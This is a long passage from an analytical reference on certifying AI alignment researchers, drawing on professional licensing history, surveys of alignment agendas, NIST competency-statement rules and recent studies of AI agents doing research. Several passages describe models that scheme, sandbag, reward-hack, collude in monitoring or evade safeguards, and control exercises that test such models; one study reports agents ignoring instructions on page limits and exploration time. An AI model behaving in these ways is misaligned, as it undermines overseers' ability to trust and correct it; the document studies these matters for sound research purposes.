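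Tim Miller, who ran the council's exams, said it was hard to attract candidates when licensing boards weren't regulating the profession. Few people with software degrees were taking the more basic engineering exam that normally comes first. Programmers could have good careers without a licence, and most employers didn't ask for one.

The low numbers show that a study of the profession and support from several official bodies are not enough to make people want a credential. They do not prove that the exam tested the wrong things, or that ACM was right about software reliability. The committee's criteria would not have directly revealed the lack of demand, because they do not cover who will require or use the credential.

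### Medicine: stricter training and fewer schools

Spidalieri and Kern preferred medicine as a precedent. American doctors founded the American Medical Association in 1847, partly out of concern about self-taught practitioners. But an association could not by itself create agreement about the science. Conventional doctors at the time competed with homeopaths and others who had quite different theories of disease, rather like the rival schools Kuhn described in early optics.

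By the time Abraham Flexner published his report on medical education in 1910, bacteriology and laboratory science had settled many of these disputes. Flexner, an educator working for the Carnegie Foundation, surveyed 155 medical schools in the United States and Canada. Many were small businesses that depended on students' fees and had poor laboratories or little access to a hospital. He measured them against Johns Hopkins, which required a college education and taught students in laboratories and at the bedside. He thought the two countries needed only 31 schools.

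Medical schools had begun to close before the report, as states raised their licensing requirements and the medical association inspected them. The report added to the pressure, and by the early 1920s nearly half of the American schools had closed or merged. The remaining schools generally had stricter admission, better laboratories and more teaching in hospitals. It is harder to establish how much patients gained, because medical knowledge was improving at the same time.

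The losses fell heavily on people who already had few ways into medicine. Five of the seven Black medical schools closed, leaving only Howard and Meharry, the two Flexner had recommended keeping. Most other schools at the time admitted few Black students or none. Most women's medical colleges also disappeared in this period, some before the report. Longer training cost more, which made it harder for students from poor families to become doctors. Spidalieri and Kern did not discuss these losses when they recommended medicine as a model.

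Medicine also took a long time. More than sixty years passed between the founding of the association and Flexner's report, and doctors still argue about medical training. The committee wondered whether cybersecurity would still exist in a similar form after that long.

### Why the results differed

By 1910 medicine had enough shared science for an inspector to tell a good school from a bad one. State boards could also stop people from practising, so a school whose graduates could not get licences had little to offer students. Software engineering had an exam, but most employers and state boards had no reason to insist on it. Digital forensics examiners do a narrow job, and courts care about their qualifications. In Britain, the most likely source of similar pressure is the government, which employs many cybersecurity workers and buys a lot of security services.

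The two precedents also went wrong in different ways. The software exam wasted some time and money, but people who ignored it could keep working. The medical reforms changed training far more, and they also closed schools that never reopened. The more power a credential has over who may work, the stronger the evidence should be that its standard is right. Mistakes are also much easier to correct while people can still get a job without the credential. For a proposed credential in alignment research, it would help to know whether researchers agree on what it should test and which employers or funders intend to require it.

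## Whether alignment research has methods stable enough to write down

Anyone certifying alignment researchers would first have to identify what they all know. A stable body of knowledge is one of four things the National Research Council's committee looked for in an occupation, along with stable roles, career ladders and agreed ethical standards.

The most complete list of what alignment researchers work on is the Shallow Review of technical AI safety, which has come out every year since 2023. The research firm Arb Research compiled the 2025 edition, which covers about 70 research agendas. The reviewers call it shallow because they spent about two hours on each entry and are not specialists in most of them, though they asked 50 researchers to check the parts those researchers knew. They left out policy and security, and they admit they mostly catch work that is far enough along to become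 a paper, so the field is probably messier than their list.

### Agendas that start from different assumptions

For most agendas, the reviewers give a "theory of change", meaning the steps by which the work is supposed to make AI safer. They also give a "target case", meaning how hard a version of the alignment problem the work is meant to handle, from average through pessimistic to worst.

The largest agenda is iterative alignment, in which developers repeatedly adjust a model to improve its outputs and check the results. The reviewers estimate that more than 500 people do this, mostly at AI companies, and they list its target case as average. Its theory of change assumes that AI progress is fairly smooth and that dangerous abilities are harder to produce than alignment. It also assumes that a model would find it hard to deceive its makers without practice, and that training it to do what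 people want will also stop it doing what they don't want. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Inference-time* (2025), an entry on steering a model while it runs, lists the same assumptions. The reviewers inferred these assumptions themselves, and noted in the 2023 edition that they hadn't seen any of the companies involved state them.

Researchers in AI control start from nearly the opposite position. They assume the worst case, in which a model is misaligned and actively trying to get around its safeguards, and ask whether people can still get useful work out of it without letting it sabotage anything.

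Agent foundations targets the same case but is much further from making systems safe. Its researchers hope to use their mathematical definitions of agency to prove which designs cannot work, and eventually to design systems that stay safe even when they reflect on themselves.

The mark on an alignment exam could depend on who wrote the answer key, because researchers who start from different assumptions can reasonably give different answers. Suppose the exam asks what to conclude when a newly trained model passes every honesty test. Someone who works on iterative alignment might answer that the training has probably worked and that the next step is wider testing. A control researcher might object that a deceptive model would pass too, so its operators should monitor it as if it were deceptive. An agent foundations researcher might think the tests are weak evidence about later systems that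 can modify themselves.

Whether alignment research has stable methods depends largely on how much researchers can learn about more capable models from experiments on today's. Scientists can often run an experiment to decide between rival theories, but alignment researchers who disagree about a future system don't have it to test. Some also fear that the first serious failure would do too much damage for anyone to learn from it.

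These assumptions conflict over how hard alignment is, but people can still combine the methods. A company may train a model to behave well and add control measures in case it doesn't. An examiner could also state the assumption in the question, for example by telling candidates that the model may be trying to deceive them. Candidates from different research agendas would then agree on more answers, but the exam would no longer test whether they can judge which assumption to work under.

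The agendas don't share a list of problems either. The reviewers compared them using a set of "orthodox" problems, which Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) describes as noncanonical and as belonging to one particular view of the field. They matched 24 agendas to the problem that human values are fragile and hard to specify, but only six to the problem that an AI system has reasons to resist shutdown or correction. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) notes that iterative alignment, the agenda with the most people, implicitly calls this framing of the problems into question.

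### Disagreement over what counts as alignment research

People usually call research "alignment" if it makes AI systems more aligned and "capabilities" if it makes them more capable. The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo argues in *Defining alignment research* that this is a poor way to sort research because a good result often does both. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, makes the model more obedient and better at carrying out tasks. Methods for reading a model's internals may also help developers get more capable behaviour from it.

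Researchers also disagree about which effects are good. Ngo traces this to deep disagreements over how AI is likely to go wrong. The harder someone thinks alignment is, the more existing research they will consider useless or harmful. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, sees most of it that way, while Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, has defended research on RLHF. The two would struggle to agree on a syllabus for a certification.

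The word "alignment" adds to the confusion. The 2024 reviewers cite Grietzer and Jha, who would rather drop the word because it has at least six meanings. These range from preventing a takeover by AI agents to making sure AI leads to good long-term outcomes.

Ngo proposes sorting research by whether it deals with a model's average or worst-case behaviour, and by whether researchers are trying to make something work, to understand the model's behaviour, or to understand the cognition behind it. He would call research "alignment" to the extent that it deals with the worst case and with cognition. The 2025 reviewers borrowed his scheme, so readers can check whether they apply it as he does.

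| Type of work | Ngo's placement | Arb Research's placement |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF (Ngo) or iterative alignment (Arb) | Engineering, pessimistic case | Engineering, average case |
| Finding concepts such as deception in a model's internals | Cognition, average case | Cognition, pessimistic case |
| Working out a model's internal algorithm | Cognition, pessimistic case | Cognition, worst case |
| AI control | Behaviour, worst case | Engineering and behaviour, worst case |
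| Agent foundations | Cognition, worst case | Cognition, worst case |

Ngo and the reviewers assign the same target case to AI control and agent foundations, and their placements of the other research areas differ by one step. Ngo concedes that the placements are subjective, and some of the entries don't match exactly, since iterative alignment covers more than RLHF. But if a certification were limited to people who work on the worst case, someone who reverse-engineers models would qualify under one classification but not the other.

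Another researcher, reviewing Ngo's post, wanted to ask different questions, including whether a method is reliable enough when no failure is acceptable, and whether the research deals with the human side of alignment as well as the AI, since people are often confused about what they want. The reviewer also suspected that deep learning, the basis of today's AI, might be the wrong way to build it, and someone with that view would be unlikely to centre an exam on neural networks.

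### How quickly the list of agendas changes

A syllabus needs to last, even when people agree on what it should contain. The CISSP is a useful benchmark because ISC2 repeats its study of the profession every three years and publishes the new exam weights. Between the 2021 and 2024 exams, security and risk management rose from 15% to 16%, software development security fell from 11% to 10%, and the other six domains kept their weights.

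To get a single figure for turnover, one can add up the absolute changes in the weights and divide by two, so that a point moved from one domain to another counts once:

½ × (|16 − 15| + |10 − 11|) = 1 percentage point in three years.

The Shallow Reviews have no weights, so the nearest equivalent is to count each agenda equally. The 2023 and 2024 editions both begin with a part on understanding existing models, which covers evaluations, interpretability (the study of models' internals) and how models learn. Each lists 12 agendas there, excluding catch-all entries and one on regulation that the reviewers considered out of scope. The 2025 edition has 25 agendas on the same subjects. An agenda counts as kept if a later edition has an entry for the same method or the same group's programme, even under a new name.

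| Period | Kept | Dropped | Added | Turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2024 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 25 points |
| 2024 to 2025 | 8 | 4 | 17 | 68 points |

These figures are far higher than the CISSP's single point, but much of the gap comes from how change is measured. A CISSP domain is much broader than an agenda in the reviews, so ISC2 can replace many of the topics in a domain without changing its weight. ISC2 revised tasks and subtasks in 2024, and the single point doesn't count those revisions.

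The reviewers also changed their categories. Nine of the 17 additions in 2025 are particular kinds of evaluation, such as tests of whether a model can copy itself to other computers. If these are moved back under the general heading for capability evaluations, turnover falls from 68 points to 50. The reviewers explain in *Methodology* that they also replaced their main division between controlling and understanding models with one between black-box and white-box work. They collected more links too, about 800 in 2025 compared with 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023. They estimate that the field grows by only about 20% a year, so most of the increase must have come from searching more thoroughly.

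An agenda can also disappear from the list while people are still working on it. Steven Byrnes's research on how the brain produces social instincts, and whether AI could have something similar, was in the 2023 edition. It was missing from the 2024 edition at first, and the reviewers restored it after he mentioned it in the comments. Activation engineering, in which researchers alter a model's internal activations to change its behaviour, was in the part on understanding models in 2023. The reviewers listed it only under control in 2024, then moved it back with interpretability in 2025. This was counted as one agenda dropped and another added, although only the entry's place in the list had changed.

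Eight of the 12 agendas listed in 2023 were still listed in 2025: capability evaluations, attacks on models to find their weaknesses, the study of odd model behaviour, activation engineering, and four other kinds of interpretability. The other four were each the project of a single person or group, such as the start-up Leap, so methods lasted better than projects. But the reviewers say they now classify agendas less by charismatic individuals and more by type of solution, so some of the missing projects may only have lost their own headings.

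Two years is a short time, though. The 2023 edition says that its author was warned the field was preparadigmatic when he entered it, and that in the five years since, "the live agendas have changed completely". A syllabus written in 2018 would have needed replacing by 2023. A heading can also stay the same while the work under it changes a lot. Interpretability was on the list throughout, but sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into simpler features that people can try to interpret, got their own entry only in 2024. A framework could include interpretability as a subject that is expected to last until the next revision, but it should treat the individual techniques as temporary.

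### Roles, careers and ethics

Some groups of alignment researchers are now large enough for a certification body to survey. The reviewers estimate that the main interpretability agenda had perhaps 80 full-time people in 2023 and more than 100 in 2024, while the number working on capability evaluations grew from roughly 60 to over 100. These are rough guesses, and many other agendas have fewer than ten people.

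The boundaries of the largest role are much less clear. The reviewers estimated that the work they now call iterative alignment involved about 1,000 people in 2023, over 1,000 in 2024 and over 500 in 2025. The estimate probably fell because nobody can say where alignment ends and the ordinary work of making a model useful begins, since half of these people are unlikely to have left during an AI boom. The 2023 author had wanted to cover only alignment, but he widened the scope after people pointed out that this would exclude evaluations and much of interpretability, which they regarded as a different kind of safety work.

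Teams change quickly too. In 2023 OpenAI had a Superalignment team of about 30 people preparing to align an AI system that could do alignment research. By late 2025 the reviewers found no named successor. They listed an alignment team, a preparedness team and a group of safety teams that included interpretability and robustness, with another planned on misalignment. A work role based on the Superalignment team would have been out of date within two years, though many of its skills were probably still in demand.

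There is less evidence about career ladders. The 2023 author called interpretability an excellent way into the field, with plenty of ready-made projects for beginners, and said that the MATS training programme worked well on average but that its results varied widely. Both help people with the first step of a career. The committee wanted a ladder linked to exams or other measures, which would require employers to agree on what a more senior researcher can do that a junior one cannot. Large AI companies can promote alignment researchers through their normal technical ranks, but independent theorists have no equivalent.

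The dispute that Ngo described makes ethical standards hard to set. Most scientists would agree that researchers should publish their methods so that others can check them. But the Machine Intelligence Research Institute kept its agent foundations work secret because it thought the results might advance AI capabilities. Researchers who did this would violate a code that required openness, while a code that forbade advancing capabilities might rule out RLHF. The 2023 edition included Yudkowsky's five criteria for judging research groups, among them secure operations and commitment to the common good. It did not score anyone on them, and presented them as a reminder of how little researchers often know about each other.

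Researchers from all the agendas would probably agree to a narrower code that forbids fabricating results and requires them to report tests that went badly and disclose who pays them. A certification body could withdraw a credential for misconduct under such a code, but the code would cover nothing specific to alignment.

### The case that the field is more settled

Some alignment researchers dislike the word "preparadigmatic". One objection is that Kuhn's theory has little clear empirical support beyond his own historical cases, so it is a weak basis for predicting how a new field will develop. Another is that Kuhn was mainly writing about sciences like physics, where rival schools may not agree on what an explanation is. Alignment researchers are instead trying to make AI that is safe and good for people, and on this view they agree about that goal and are confused only about how to reach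 it.

Critics of the word also doubt that the field will ever have a theory as elegant as those in physics. AI agents may be more like living things, which biologists can study productively without relying on a few simple laws. If so, researchers might understand each other well and share most of their methods long before anyone develops such a theory.

The comparison with biology is a good reason not to delay credentials until the field has a grand theory. The claim about shared goals is harder to accept, because an examiner has to mark particular results, and Ngo found that researchers disagree about whether those results help.

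The word can also encourage bad habits. Some researchers take it to mean that they should explain their ways of thinking to each other at length until they reach a shared view. Others reply that a paradigm wins by solving problems that its rivals already consider important, as Franklin's did. For someone drafting a framework, this suggests looking for results that impress researchers from several agendas.

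*AI Alignment: A Contemporary Survey*, a long overview in ACM Computing Surveys, could already serve as a syllabus. It organises the field around four aims for AI systems: robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality. It also separates training a system to be aligned from checking afterwards whether it is. A teacher could base a course on it and examine students on what RLHF is and where it fails, and a certificate in the alignment literature would be defensible. The survey would be less help with a certification of practical skill, because it is meant to cover many approaches, and knowing about them all is different from being able to carry one out.

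In early 2026, Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, claimed progress more directly in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*. He wrote that as models become more capable, they are also becoming more aligned on several measures, including how well they comply with the written specification of their behaviour. If researchers can agree that one model follows its specification better than another, they share at least one standard for judging work, which is part of what a paradigm provides.

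Barak acknowledges that his graphs show his intuitions, and he thinks alignment is improving too slowly for the rising stakes. He lists as unsolved dishonesty, vulnerability to deliberate attacks, and reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its makers wanted. His optimism also depends on models not scheming or colluding much, since developers use some models to monitor others. He warns that if models did start scheming, even measuring their alignment would be hard. Better scores therefore give little reassurance to control researchers, who assume that models may already be scheming.

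Barak also expects progress to take many rounds of experiments, and he wants researchers to study systems with vast numbers of agents as well as single conversations. So even if he is right that the field has useful measures, people who learn today's methods will have to learn others fairly soon.

### What could be written down for each subfield

Evaluations are the strongest candidate for a stable method. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) has 183 paper listings under evaluations, and half of them are in two categories that go back to the first edition, capability evaluations (34) and attacks on models (57). The tasks are fairly easy to name. An evaluator has to decide what ability to test, write the test, run it on enough cases and work out how much the result depends on chance. They should also check whether the model could detect that it was being tested.

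Evaluators still argue about what some of their tests measure. Some tests are meant to detect sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly to hide what it can do. Critics say the scenarios are contrived and the models may only be acting out the role the scenario suggests. Public tests also lose value once developers train new models on them, which the 2024 reviewers expected to happen quickly. A framework for evaluators should therefore focus on experimental design and statistics, and keep the names of current tests in a list that is easy to replace.

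In interpretability, a framework could describe techniques, but success would be hard to define. Some researchers want to reverse-engineer a model completely. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) describes an agenda whose researchers would rather use light tools, such as probes, on concrete problems like finding a hidden goal. Both groups could agree on whether a student has trained a probe correctly, but they might disagree on whether a probe that catches most lies, for reasons nobody understands, is good research. A certificate in techniques is therefore realistic now, but certifying interpretability researchers would require choosing between these two views of success.

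AI control had perhaps ten people working on its main agenda in 2023, and may still have too few practitioners for a proper job task analysis. But it has an exercise that would make a good practical exam. Evaluators secretly replace a model with one they have made to misbehave, then run a simulation until the safeguards catch the model, it causes a catastrophe, or the scenario runs out. A candidate could design the safeguards, and examiners could count how often they worked, so even people who doubt that models will ever scheme could agree on the score.

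Iterative alignment has the opposite problem, with many practitioners and no clear boundary. An AI company could easily write down what its staff do when they train a model on human ratings, but much of the list would be general machine learning engineering. A drafter should decide openly whether to call these people alignment researchers, because including them could make them the majority in any survey.

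A framework for agent foundations could list little beyond the mathematics a newcomer needs, which universities already test. Some of the field's agendas also have very few researchers. The reviewers estimated that two people were working on Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical theory of agents in 2023, so anyone who wanted to know what that work requires could have asked them.

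## Drafting a competency framework for alignment roles

Evaluations seemed the easiest part of alignment research to write down as competencies, and agent foundations the hardest. Drafting a few statements for each, in the form NIST uses, is a fairly easy way to find out how much of a researcher's job a framework could describe.

### Published descriptions of alignment jobs

A competency framework can start from what people in the field have written about their own jobs. *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, a guide from about 2022, adapts a list of roles by the researcher Rohin Shah. Research leads propose and run projects, and they add value mainly by choosing good ones. Research contributors add value mainly by quickly carrying out projects that others propose. The roles overlap, because a contributor still has to decide what to try next.

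Both contributor and lead jobs can be empirical or theoretical, although in May 2022 the guide's author knew of theoretical contributor jobs at only one organisation, ARC. Empirical contributors need strong programming skills and moderate research taste, which is roughly the ability to choose problems worth working on. Empirical leads need strong taste but only moderate programming skills. Theoretical leads need "extremely strong" taste, according to the guide.

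Job titles don't help much to tell these roles apart. DeepMind called its staff either research scientists or research engineers, while OpenAI called everyone a "Member of Technical Staff".

MATS Research classifies people rather than jobs. Connectors start new lines of research, Iterators run experiments within existing ones, and Amplifiers manage people and projects so that others get more done. Kidd's *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, the 2024 report on MATS's first round of interviews, draws on 31 conversations with senior researchers, funders and others. MATS Research found that safety teams at the largest AI companies wanted Iterators more than Amplifiers, while organisations with 10 to 30 staff wanted Amplifiers more.

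Organisations still strongly preferred Iterators in late 2025. But most of the technical organisations that MATS Research interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over running experiments day to day.

A work role in the NICE Framework is a group of tasks, so a drafter cannot turn each MATS type directly into a role. An engineer who builds evaluations will usually be an Iterator, and a conceptual researcher is closest to a Connector. Someone who leads empirical research needs to be a bit of both. Amplifiers would need their own role, but much of it would be ordinary management. MATS Research describes its research managers as Amplifiers who guide, coordinate and support researchers.

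MATS found that at the leading AI companies, one group explores new safety ideas and another builds them into products. The second group might have to reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. Outsiders can't study this work, so anyone drafting a framework would need the companies' staff to describe it, much as NIST needed FBI investigators for its cybercrime role.

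### NIST's rules and deletions

A first draft of a task statement for an evaluation engineer might read "Ensure that evaluations are accurate and avoid contaminated questions". Contaminated questions are ones the model saw during training. NIST's *Task Knowledge Skill (TKS) Statements Authoring Guide for Workforce Frameworks* (2021) gives three reasons to reject this draft. "Ensure" turns the task into an objective and leaves it unclear who does the work. The draft also contains two ideas instead of one. Finally, it uses "avoid", although statements should be affirmative. "Identify test questions that appear in a model's training data" would be acceptable.

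A statement can follow these rules and still be too broad to be useful. In December 2025 NIST removed "Skill in implementing countermeasures" and "Skill in developing technical reports" as overly broad. In April 2026 it removed "Skill in allocating resources" and "Knowledge of industry standards and best practices" for the same reason. All four had the correct form, but an employer would learn almost nothing from them about whom to hire.

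In the same update, NIST kept one broad statement but made it more specific. "Skill in creating policies" became "Skill in creating policies that reflect legal, regulatory, and organizational requirements". An assessor can now check a policy against those requirements.

Competency statements for alignment researchers should be at least as specific as NIST's. Two assessors who watch the same candidate should reach the same verdict, and researchers from rival agendas should accept each statement as a description of competent work. The statements in the next three tables are illustrations written for this reference, and no employer or standards body has adopted them.

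### An engineer who builds evaluations

| Task | Knowledge | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Identify test questions that appear in a model's training data | Knowledge of how test questions enter training data | Skill in searching large text collections for near-duplicates |
| Estimate the sampling error of evaluation results | Knowledge of statistical dependence between test cases | Skill in calculating confidence intervals for evaluation scores |
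| Compare a model's behaviour with and without signs of testing | Knowledge of cues that distinguish tests from ordinary use | Skill in writing matched test scenarios |

The task on sampling error does best. Suppose a model misbehaves in 30 of 200 test cases, a rate of 15%. If the cases are independent, a standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10% to 20%. Now suppose the engineer wrote only 20 scenarios and made ten versions of each by changing names and places. If all ten versions of a scenario produce the same behaviour, she has 20 observations, of which three went badly, and the interval runs from about 3% to 38%. A competent candidate would ask how the cases were related before calculating anything. Two assessors could agree on whether a candidate did so without needing an opinion about how hard alignment is.

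Searching for contaminated questions is also easy to assess. An examiner can hide 50 copied or lightly reworded questions in a collection of text and count how many a candidate finds.

Comparing a model's behaviour with and without signs of testing is harder to assess reliably. Assessors can check that two scenarios have the same length, difficulty and stakes, but they may disagree about whether a model could still tell them apart. Researchers from rival agendas could accept the task because it only involves comparing behaviour. If the task were "Determine whether a model is aligned", a control researcher would object that no such test can settle the question.

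The skills also have to stay narrow. "Skill in designing evaluations" is about as broad as "Skill in implementing countermeasures", and NIST would probably delete it. A drafter could revise it as NIST revised the statement about policies, for example to "Skill in designing evaluations that separate inability from refusal". A model that doesn't answer a question about making a toxin may lack the knowledge or may be refusing to share it. A good evaluation can distinguish these cases, and an assessor can check whether it does.

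The career guide quotes a test that DeepMind used for research engineers at the time: anyone who could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours was probably worth interviewing. Assessors can compare the reproduced results with the published ones, so they should rarely disagree. But a few hundred hours is about two months of full-time work, while the CISSP exam takes three hours.

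### A lead of empirical research

| Task | Knowledge | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Design experiments that separate rival explanations of a model's behaviour | Knowledge of confounding in training experiments | Skill in choosing control conditions |
| Set conditions for abandoning a hypothesis | Knowledge of statistical power | Skill in estimating how many test cases an experiment needs |
| Choose research questions for a team | Knowledge of open problems in alignment research | Skill in choosing research questions that are worth pursuing |

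Experimental design is harder to judge than programming, but assessors can often still agree on it. Suppose a team trains a model to stop agreeing with users' mistakes, and afterwards it agrees with fewer of them. The training may have made the model more truthful, or just more likely to disagree with users whether or not they are right. A candidate should propose also testing the model on cases where the user is right, because otherwise the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Assessors from any research agenda should be able to recognize the need for this test.

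Deciding when to abandon a hypothesis takes judgement, but part of it is arithmetic that an examiner can test. Statistical power is the chance that an experiment will detect a real effect. If a new training method reduces misbehaviour from 15% to 10%, a comparison with 200 independent cases for each model has a power of only about one third. A lead who dropped the method because the experiment missed the improvement would be giving up something that works. Raising the power to 80% would take nearly 700 cases for each model.

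The draft does not work for the task of choosing the research question. "Knowledge of open problems in alignment research" is as broad as the knowledge of best practices that NIST removed, and people working on different research agendas would list different problems. Limiting the statement to one agenda, such as interpretability, would help, but the matching skill statement is harder to fix.

### A conceptual or mathematical researcher

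| Task | Knowledge | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Prove properties of formal models of agents | Knowledge of decision theory | Skill in constructing mathematical proofs |
| Find counterexamples to proposed definitions | Knowledge of published definitions of agency | Skill in constructing cases that a definition misclassifies |
| Define informal concepts mathematically | Knowledge of formal models of goals | Skill in judging whether a definition fits the intended concept |

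Mathematicians usually agree on whether a proof is valid, so skill in constructing proofs is easy to assess. This skill does not distinguish alignment researchers from other mathematicians, but NIST allows several frameworks to share a skill statement when more than one field needs it. However, a valid proof may be about a model of agents that is not worth studying.

Finding counterexamples is more specific to alignment work. Suppose a paper defines a system as having a goal if it reliably ends up in the same state from many starting points. A candidate might point out that a ball in a bowl always rolls to the bottom, so by this definition the ball has a goal. Most assessors would give her credit. But an assessor who thinks that goals come in degrees might reply that the ball has a very simple goal and the definition is fine. Assessors can apply the word "misclassifies" consistently only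 if they already agree on which systems have goals, which is part of what the researchers are trying to work out.

For the last task the disagreement is complete, because an assessor cannot judge whether a definition of "goal" fits the intended concept without a view of that concept, and those views differ between agendas. According to the career guide, theoretical leads need research taste so badly because they get so little feedback from reality. An empirical lead who chooses a bad question may notice that her experiments aren't working, but a theorist can prove theorems for years without a similar warning. Assessors therefore have the least evidence to judge candidates for the role that depends most on taste.

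### Why research taste resists drafting

MATS defines research taste more broadly than the career guide does, to include scoping a project sensibly and setting priorities without constant guidance. Its interviewers concluded that taste was perhaps the most essential skill and the most elusive.

"Skill in choosing research questions that are worth pursuing" follows NIST's rules about form because it starts correctly, has one idea and is affirmative. An assessor can watch someone choose a question, but she cannot tell whether it was worth pursuing until much later, if at all. By then, the result will also depend on luck, colleagues and computing budgets.

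A drafter could try to make the statement more specific by adding a standard, as NIST did for policies. Assessors could check for "skill in choosing research questions that reflect the agenda's priorities," for example. That wording would suit an Iterator, who works within an agenda, but it would count against a Connector, whose job is to start a new one.

Another approach is to divide research taste into separate skills. Before a project starts, a good lead can usually estimate the resources it will need, find out who has tried it before, and name the result that would change her mind. Assessors could agree reasonably well on whether someone has these skills, and a programme should probably teach and test them. But someone could do all three carefully and still be working on a question that nobody needs answered.

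Prediction is easier to score. An examiner could describe ten finished but unpublished experiments and ask candidates which ones worked. The test would measure part of what people mean by taste, because a researcher who can predict results wastes less time on ideas that fail. It would not show whether a candidate can tell an important result from a trivial one.

The remaining option is to rely on people who have watched the candidate work. MATS's interviewees wanted mentors to write structured evaluations that rate taste, speed, independence and communication. They gave an evaluation weight only if they knew the mentor and how the mentor rated other people. They also thought a three-month project was often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from someone who does well under close supervision. Such an evaluation is useful to an employer, but it rests on the mentor's own taste,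 so two assessors from rival agendas cannot use it as a common standard.

### How far NICE codifies research

Drafters of an alignment framework might hope to copy the research role in cybersecurity's framework. CISA's *Technology Research and Development* describes people who research software systems to develop new capabilities and study technology for possible vulnerabilities. CISA reproduces version 2.0.0 of the framework's components, which lists 23 task, 73 knowledge and 22 skill statements for the role.

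Most of the tasks describe engineering. They include "Develop reverse engineering tools", "Identify anomalous network activity" and "Identify critical technology procurement requirements". None involves choosing a research question, forming a hypothesis or designing an experiment. Two skills involve building mathematical and statistical models, and several involve writing and communication.

The skill closest to research judgement is "Skill in solving problems". CISA's *Skill in solving problems* shows that the framework also assigns it to cybersecurity teachers, curriculum developers and executives, so it does little to describe a researcher. It is surely broader than "Skill in allocating resources", but neither of NIST's last two lists of changes mentions it. NIST removes broad statements when users point them out, so perhaps nobody has pointed out this one.

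An older version of the role was slightly more ambitious. NICCS's *Technology Research and Development*, on the US government's cybersecurity training site, includes "Skill in using scientific rules and methods to solve problems". The US Department of Defense has kept that statement in its own catalogue, but DoD Cyber Exchange lists it as core for no role and only as "additional" for research and development specialists. The statement may have been too vague to base a requirement on.

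The department has tried to describe judgement too. Its catalogue, also on DoD Cyber Exchange, includes skill in developing or recommending approaches to problems with incomplete information or no precedent, which is core for a role that resembles a data scientist's. NIST's rules would split this skill into several statements. An assessor would still have trouble with the central one, since a problem without precedent has no known answer to compare a candidate's approach with.

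The older NICE role separated junior researchers from senior ones by their records. An intermediate specialist should have completed three distinct projects, and an advanced one five "with outstanding results", preferably with a master's degree or doctorate. This is a sensible way to hire, but the framework doesn't define what makes results outstanding. NICE has therefore codified the engineering that surrounds research and left whoever reads the CV to judge the research itself, even though people in cybersecurity agree far more about their field's problems than alignment researchers do about theirs.

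### Whether AI agents are taking over the parts that can be written down

The drafts worked best for programming, statistics and experimental design. AI agents are getting better at these same skills, so an accurate framework could soon describe work that people no longer do.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but not yet published. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them, which is close to alignment. The other sought a way to detect when the data given to a model that works with tables has changed in character. The experimenters gave each paper's research question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and extra money for computing. Researchers who wrote the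 original papers then graded the results as if they were conference submissions.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. People fixed a bug in the agent software, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

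Both papers were clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents began with hypotheses much like the original authors', then abandoned them after small tests with hand-picked or synthetic data. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats and continued in the same direction. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

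This only partly fits the view that AI takes over execution and leaves taste to people. The agents ran experiments too small to support their conclusions, although the need for adequate statistical power was easy to write down. So was the need to set conditions for abandoning a hypothesis. The agents also ignored plain instructions about page limits and how long to explore. A framework could usefully include several things that the agents did badly.

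The sample was very small, and the graders had already answered the questions in their own way and knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in different agent software and saw nearly all the same failures. They plan to test newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5, which may do better.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports a more optimistic result on a different kind of problem. It covers ten known failures, such as deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to get around a model's safeguards. For each failure, a team of five agents running Opus 4.8 invented training methods and tried them on a small model. Each attempt trained for about 30 minutes on one processor. The agents could see the names of three to five public tests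 and their scores on them, but not the questions.

For each test, the researchers measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score a method had closed:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) ÷ (1 − baseline)

If the untrained model scores 0.6 and the trained one 0.8, the method has closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if even one test shows no improvement. This discourages methods that do well on only one test. A separate check disqualified any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

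The agents' top method for each of the ten failures also improved the model's score on a test the agents had not been told about. Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they proposed 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

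That comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human participants could not test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts and so benefited from luck. The participants may also have been weaker than the best researchers at AI companies. Two of the three authors work at Anthropic or in its fellows programme, and Anthropic makes the model they tested.

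A second comparison is more relevant to research taste. The researchers started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. Both groups did about equally well, which suggests that an experienced person's choice of starting point added little on these problems. The experiment does not show that human research was useless to the agents, because all of them had read the same literature and they could abandon the human idea after giving it a fair try.

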